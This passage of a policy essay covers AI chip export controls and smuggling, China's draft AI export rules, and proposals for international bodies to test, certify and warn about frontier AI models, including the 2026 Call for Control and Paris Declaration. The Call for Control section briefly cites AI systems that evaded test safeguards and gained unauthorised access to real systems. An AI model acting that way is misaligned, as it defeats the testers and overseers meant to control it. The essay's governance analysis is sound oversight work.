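Chips are easier to smuggle than bus-sized machines. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Grunewald and Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Such a wide range is evidence of poor coverage, since nobody knows even roughly how many chips get past the controls.

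In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced it had broken up a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips. The shipments had begun in October 2024, and investigators knew of them before the announcement. Prosecutors said the smugglers had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fictitious company. Toshiba had similarly misdescribed its machines, and in both cases officials could have discovered this by inspecting the goods.

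On the day of that announcement, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell one of the same chips, the H200, to approved customers in China if the US government received 25 per cent of the revenue. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began judging applications to sell such chips case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. In November 2025, as part of a trade truce with China, it had suspended for one year a new rule that automatically extended restrictions to firms at least half owned by a restricted company.

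These changes make coordination harder. The Dutch and Japanese governments accepted lost sales and Chinese anger because Washington said the danger was serious. They may be slower to do so again if Washington can trade its own controls away. American controls also expanded from hardware to the models themselves in June 2026, when the Commerce Department blocked foreign access to Anthropic's best models.

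### China's draft controls on AI

China has started to build its own system of AI export controls. On October 16, 2026, its commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 technologies, some of them involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft would cover the deployment of restricted models abroad, but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

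Technology already public through open-source releases or research papers would be exempt, and new open-source exports would go through simplified licensing. The exemption for existing releases is realistic, since nobody can recall them. For new releases, the licence could be a formality or could give Beijing a chance to stop a dangerous model before publication, depending on how closely officials would examine each model.

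For now, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, until a final list takes effect, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The Chinese government could therefore learn about some models before anyone abroad can test them. Whether it learned anything about their dangers would depend on what companies had to disclose.

The American and Chinese measures restrict different things. Washington's June order cut off foreign users' access to a closed model. China's draft would allow such access but require a licence to deploy a restricted model abroad, even if the developer kept its weights secret. The two governments share no body where they could compare these rules, since China is outside Wassenaar and CoCom existed partly to keep technology from it. A developer or customer restricted by one country's rules may therefore find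 a gap in the other's.

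## Proposals for an international AI body

Researchers have for years proposed international bodies that could close the gaps between national rules on AI, and in 2026 heads of government began to discuss creating one. The proposals differ in how much power they would transfer from governments and companies to the international body. Most cover setting rules in far more detail than sharing warnings.

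### Four models from 2023

Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, listed eight tasks for international institutions and grouped them into four models.

A Commission on Frontier AI would resemble the UN's climate science panel. Its experts would agree on what is known about the risks but would not test particular models or make decisions. The climate panel's latest assessment drew on 14,000 scientific papers, and there was much less research on advanced AI. Ho and colleagues suspected that AI might advance too quickly for such a commission and that less formal panels might work better.

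An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help countries apply them, and perhaps check that they did. The checks could range from countries' own reports to inspections of large data centres, but governments would find intrusive checks harder to accept. Members could pressure non-members by restricting their access to AI technology or refusing their AI exports.

A Frontier AI Collaborative would buy or build advanced models and share them with countries that have none. Its experts could study new threats early and use the models to repair flaws in critical infrastructure, much as selected organisations did with Claude Mythos Preview. However, any model good enough for this work would also be dangerous if it leaked.

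An AI Safety Project would give researchers computing power and access to models so they could study risks and safeguards. It might produce better tests, but it would depend on companies for access and could draw away their safety staff.

None of the eight tasks is to warn countries about dangerous capabilities. Under these models, a country that discovered one might have common standards and even inspectors to call on, but no office would have a duty to warn everyone else.

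### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries by checking whether they had adopted common standards and were able to enforce them. National regulators would monitor companies and act against violations. The organisation could also monitor companies directly for governments that lacked the staff and asked for help.

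In one version, a company would need a licence to train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, and a data centre would need one if it had more than 1,000 advanced chips. These limits work well together because, at the chip speed assumed earlier for data-centre inspections, an unlicensed data centre would have to run for about a month to train a model that needed a licence. But 10²⁴ is a hundredth of the threshold that several governments have since used or proposed. Trager and colleagues expected regulators to adjust the figure as training methods improved.

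Members would enforce the system through trade, by banning imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries and ending exports of advanced chips to them. To keep its own certificate, a country might have to write both bans into its laws. Punishing a violator, which usually takes political effort, would then be the default, and governments would have to make an effort to avoid it. The weakness is that if one large market left, many other members could follow.

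Aviation works in a similar way. The UN's aviation agency audits countries but does not ground planes. The United States can ban the airlines of a country that falls below the agency's standards, and other governments can make their own decisions.

The threat of a trade ban would work best against countries that depend on others for markets or chips. The United States has many of the leading developers and chip designers, and few countries could refuse every product made with American AI. The system would therefore constrain the United States only if its government were willing to comply.

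### Using chips to enforce the rules

Belfield described four institutions that could reinforce one another. The first is national regulation, with risk assessments before large training runs and independent tests before release. The second is an International AI Agency, which would set standards and check companies and data centres directly. It would start by comparing companies' published promises with what they did, then add remote monitoring, and eventually inspect data centres.

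The third institution, a Secure Chips Agreement, would help enforce the agency's findings. Members would sell large quantities of the best chips only to countries the agency had found compliant. Other countries could not rely on stockpiled chips for long, because new chips soon outperform old ones. Reports from just six companies, including Nvidia and the manufacturer TSMC, would be enough to start a register of who owns the chips.

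The fourth proposal is a partnership between the United States, its allies and companies to train frontier models together. It would start with a pilot project and eventually absorb the remaining private projects. Its members could see everything it trained, but few independent developers would be left to notice its mistakes.

Belfield thought the agency would probably start without China, because the United States and its allies fear espionage and China objects to the existing chip controls. The chip agreement would therefore put pressure on many countries but leave out one of the two most important. Belfield expected the full system to take years or decades.

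### Warnings, monopolies and coalitions

*International AI Institutions*, a review from the Institute for Law and AI, sorted 49 proposals into seven models. It found relatively few proposals for emergency response, the model closest to an alarm system. In one, by a researcher named Gutierrez, an international body would issue "red notices" about dangerous AI systems, much as Interpol does about wanted people. States would decide by supermajority, and developers could challenge a notice before an arbitration board. The review also cited a neglected precedent, the 1986 convention that requires early notice of nuclear accidents.

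At the other extreme, Andrea Miotti proposed a single international facility for the most advanced AI and a ban on training models above a set size anywhere else. Detection would then mean finding secret projects and monitoring the facility.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei offered a less centralised plan in a June 2026 essay. As Ryan (2026) describes it in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, governments would require independent testing of powerful models and could block or reverse a release. Democracies would coordinate their rules, share chips with trusted partners and restrict rivals' access.

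Ryan objects that such a coalition could not detect dangers outside its borders, and that excluded countries would have little reason to accept its rules. Ryan instead proposes starting with a UN process on verification and ending with a broader body that could certify or restrict the most dangerous models. The coalition would probably be faster to set up, but if it excluded China, it would have to test Chinese models from outside, as Western institutes already do.

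The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) calls for a UN platform. Companies and research institutions would have to share risk information, and the UN's scientific panel would help classify risks and give early warning. Experts would discuss routine risks, and national leaders could meet to discuss the most serious ones. The platform would start with a mandate from the General Assembly and might later gain binding powers through treaties.

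| Design | Who detects | Who decides | What forces compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Experts review research but don't test models | Governments | Nothing |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | National regulators, perhaps with international inspectors | Governments, following common standards | Trade or technology restrictions, if members adopt them |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Its own experts | Its members, for the models it controls | Loss of access to its models |
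| AI Safety Project | Its researchers, if companies give access | Companies and governments | Nothing |
| International AI Organization | National regulators | National regulators | Import and export bans |
| International AI Agency with the Secure Chips Agreement | National regulators and the agency's monitors | National regulators, while the agency judges compliance | Loss of access to chips |
| US-led partnership | The project's own staff | The participating governments and companies | Access to chips |
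| Coalition of democracies | Independent testers | Member governments | National law, and chip restrictions on outsiders |
| UN platform | Companies, research institutions and states | States | Possible future treaties |

### The Call for Control

On September 21, 2026, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They cited AI systems that had evaded test safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. They wanted companies to accept mandatory testing before release and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They also wanted governments to share reports of serious incidents.

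The signatories' most ambitious request was for UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that would set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. They did not say who would set the thresholds, who would decide whether a model had crossed one, or what states would have to do once they met.

The Call stayed open for other leaders to sign. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reported a day later that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed. Stanciuc counted 21 signatory countries, possibly because Finland's president and prime minister had both signed.

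Two days after the Call, France convened a UN Security Council meeting on AI. Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face spoke. Amodei asked governments to agree that AI must not help build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing. Altman said laboratories in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone, according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

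The American government disagreed. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that worries about control did not justify pausing AI or constraining it with a new global governance structure, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). He added that the United States wanted its allies to share in the technology's benefits. The next day, it became public that the White House had asked for new models to be held back from Britain's testers.

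China's ambassador, Fu Cong, objected instead to exclusive technology blocs and said that every country should be free to choose its AI. China has also proposed its own body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, so it may accept an international body that treats it as an equal. But Fu also urged countries to promote open-source models, and a body that tried to stop the release of dangerous models' weights would conflict with that policy.

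In 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in which states discuss policy. Neither can give orders to developers. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair and one of Ho's co-authors, told the Security Council that the dangers were "real and imminent". The panel could advise on thresholds, but it would need access to models or test results to tell when a model had crossed them.

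The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, plans to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to broker a global agreement on AI. The foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the UN Security Council that Britain would seek a single set of safety standards. The G20 is a useful forum because both the United States and China belong to it, but it works by consensus, so either country could block a deal.

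### What the Paris Declaration added

On November 9, nine governments and nine companies signed a more cautious text, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). It builds on existing institutions, including the international network of safety institutes. The signatories agreed to develop a common framework for evaluating models and to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format. They supported rapid alerts but committed only to exploring whether a "cooperation mechanism" would help.

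| | Call for Control | Paris Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Date | September 21, 2026, then open to more leaders | November 9, 2026 |
| Testing | Mandatory before release | Developers support independent evaluation "where appropriate" |
| Warnings | Governments share reports of serious incidents | Governments and companies also share early signs of serious harm |
| New body | Explore an institution for standards, verification and convening | Explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help |
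| Countries that signed | Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone, the United Kingdom |
| Other signatories | The European Commission | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Synthesia |
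| Notable absences | The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India, as of September 22 | The United States, China, India, Germany, the European Commission, Google, Meta, and all Chinese developers |

Only five countries appear on both lists. Eight of the ten members of the network of safety institutes support at least one of the two texts, and the United States and South Korea support neither. The Paris text gained the support of three governments with their own safety institutes, Britain, France and Japan, but it calls on them to do less.

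The Paris text goes further in some respects. Developers promised to have ways of shutting down the models they control, including during training and internal use. This would cover the internal models that caused most of the trouble in the Hugging Face incident. The text also covers signs that serious harm may be coming, so a government could send an alert about a capability before anyone had used it. Policymakers promised confidential channels for whistleblowers, which could be very important because insiders exposed some of the worst violations of nuclear and export rules.

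But the text sets no deadlines or penalties and doesn't say who would run the alert system. Its promise to support independent evaluation also goes no further than existing practices, so testers gain no new right of access.

### Can such a body work without Washington and Beijing?

Chatham House argues that neither of the two leading AI powers could accept an enforceable agreement under current conditions. The United States can regulate its companies at home and has no reason to let others constrain them. China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential weights and training methods. On this view, governments may cooperate seriously only after a crisis.

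The part of this argument about the United States seems stronger after 2026. The US government restricted Anthropic's models, set up its own tests and demanded incident reports, all without an international body. Yet two of the largest American developers signed the Paris Declaration, and their chief executives asked the Security Council for common rules. Companies can't make commitments for their government, but their support makes it harder for officials to argue that international standards would ruin the industry.

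Another possible answer is to start with a smaller group. Trager and colleagues thought that allied countries would share secrets more readily and could act sooner, but that countries outside the group might then reject their standards. The larger problem is that a group without the United States and China would have almost no authority over frontier developers, though it could still test public models and prepare its own defences.

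International inspections could leak secrets, even between friendly countries. Inspectors who examine a frontier model could learn how to build one, and a hacker could steal whatever their agency stored. Trager and colleagues propose that national regulators act as a "firewall", so that the international organisation would never handle the companies' secrets. The organisation would then have to trust the regulators, including any that wanted to protect a national champion.

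Some secrets could still leak through the standards. To set a sensible computing threshold, officials need to know how efficiently companies can train models. They could estimate this from the computing power a model used and its test scores, without seeing the method. A government could also recommend a standard without explaining the reason, or brief only the head of the organisation. Either approach would protect the secret but make the recommendation less persuasive.

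Historical precedents support both sides of the debate over how long negotiations would take. The IAEA had existed for 40 years before it got its strongest inspection rules. Talks on checking compliance with the ban on biological weapons collapsed in 2001 after a decade of work, when the United States rejected a draft. But in 1944, 52 governments took only about a month to negotiate the convention that created the UN's aviation agency. Trager and colleagues hoped that governments could agree on the structure of an AI organisation within six months of a summit and leave the detailed standards for later.

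The aviation example is encouraging but may not apply well to AI, because the major powers all wanted safe international flights. Ryan draws a more modest lesson from the failure over biological weapons, which is that verification is hard, so design work should start early.

Companies or governments could also capture the body. Britain promised its AI institute £100 million over its first two years, which Chatham House says is less than major laboratories spend in a week. An underfunded body would rely on developers for experts, computing power and its understanding of the risks. Company employees helped write some of the main proposals, including those of Ho and Trager. The employees' expertise was useful, but people with less at stake should write the final rules.

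Trager and colleagues suggest a board that includes technical experts, civil society, and countries with and without frontier developers. They also point to an organisation that certifies sustainable timber, in which environmental, social and economic groups have equal votes. Rules like these make capture harder, but they do little to reduce the body's dependence on companies for information. To reduce that dependence, the body would need its own budget and at least a few people who could check a company's claims.

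The objection about concentrated power applies most to Miotti's single facility and Belfield's partnership. Whoever controlled the only frontier project could use it against rivals or citizens, and a single theft could give its models to people who would misuse them. The Institute for Law and AI's review also cites Howard, who thinks central control over advanced models would favour today's most powerful laboratories. A body that holds no models and can't stop anyone from building them largely avoids this danger, but it has less power to contain a dangerous model.

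### A small body for warnings and meetings

A middle design would leave detection to many institutes, companies, researchers and victims, and enforcement to governments. A small central office would receive warnings, pass them on and call governments together. This office would resemble the institution in the Call for Control, but would do little of that institution's work on standards and verification.

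| Power | Whose consent it needs |
|---|---|
| Receive warnings from anyone | The senders, and governments whose secrecy laws restrict what they can send |
| Ask the developer's government to respond by a deadline | That government, in advance |
| Alert all members if the government objects or misses the deadline | All members, in advance |
| Arrange a second test by another country's institute | For a public model, only the institute's; for an unreleased one, the developer's and in practice its government's |
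| Convene members | The members, when they adopt the founding rules |

The office would not need the power to enter a company, hold model weights or stop a release. The most important power on the list is sending an alert over a government's objection, because without it the country with the most to lose could withhold a warning. It is also the power the United States and China would be least likely to accept.

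Giving the developer's government a head start might make the arrangement more acceptable. The office could, for example, wait seven days before alerting other members, so that government could check the warning and protect its own systems first. If defenders have four months before an open-weight model catches up, the delay would use about 6 per cent of their time. The White House's request in September, by contrast, set no public limit on how long British testers would have to wait.

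The office would also need different triggers for alerts and meetings. Take the three independent testers from the earlier comparison of one body with many, and suppose they test 30 harmless models a year. They would raise about four false alarms a year if one tester's finding were enough to trigger a response, but only one every four or five years if two had to agree. The numbers are invented, but they suggest that one credible finding should be enough for a confidential alert to technical staff, while a meeting of ministers should usually require a second. Technical staff can deal with four false alarms a year, but ministers would probably stop attending if they were called to that many unnecessary meetings.

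For incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face, one report from a victim should be enough for the office to ask every developer to look for a match.

The members would also have to agree on a short list of capability thresholds, because companies set their own and don't all measure the same things. The UN panel could propose and update the list, and the network of safety institutes could write the tests. Neither would have to join the new office. The office would still need a few technical experts of its own to tell a serious warning from a rival's complaint.

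If the United States and China did not join, the office could still circulate warnings from victims in member countries and findings about public models, including Chinese open-weight ones. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft could report to it voluntarily, but the US government might ask them to stop. The office would have no reliable way to learn about unreleased models, even though warnings about those would give defenders the most time to prepare.

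Britain could propose the office at the G20 in 2027 as a set of rules for warnings, with no treaty and no inspectors. If the United States or China blocked it, the countries that signed the Paris Declaration could set it up themselves and let others join later. They have already agreed that alerts are essential, so they would mainly need to decide who receives them.
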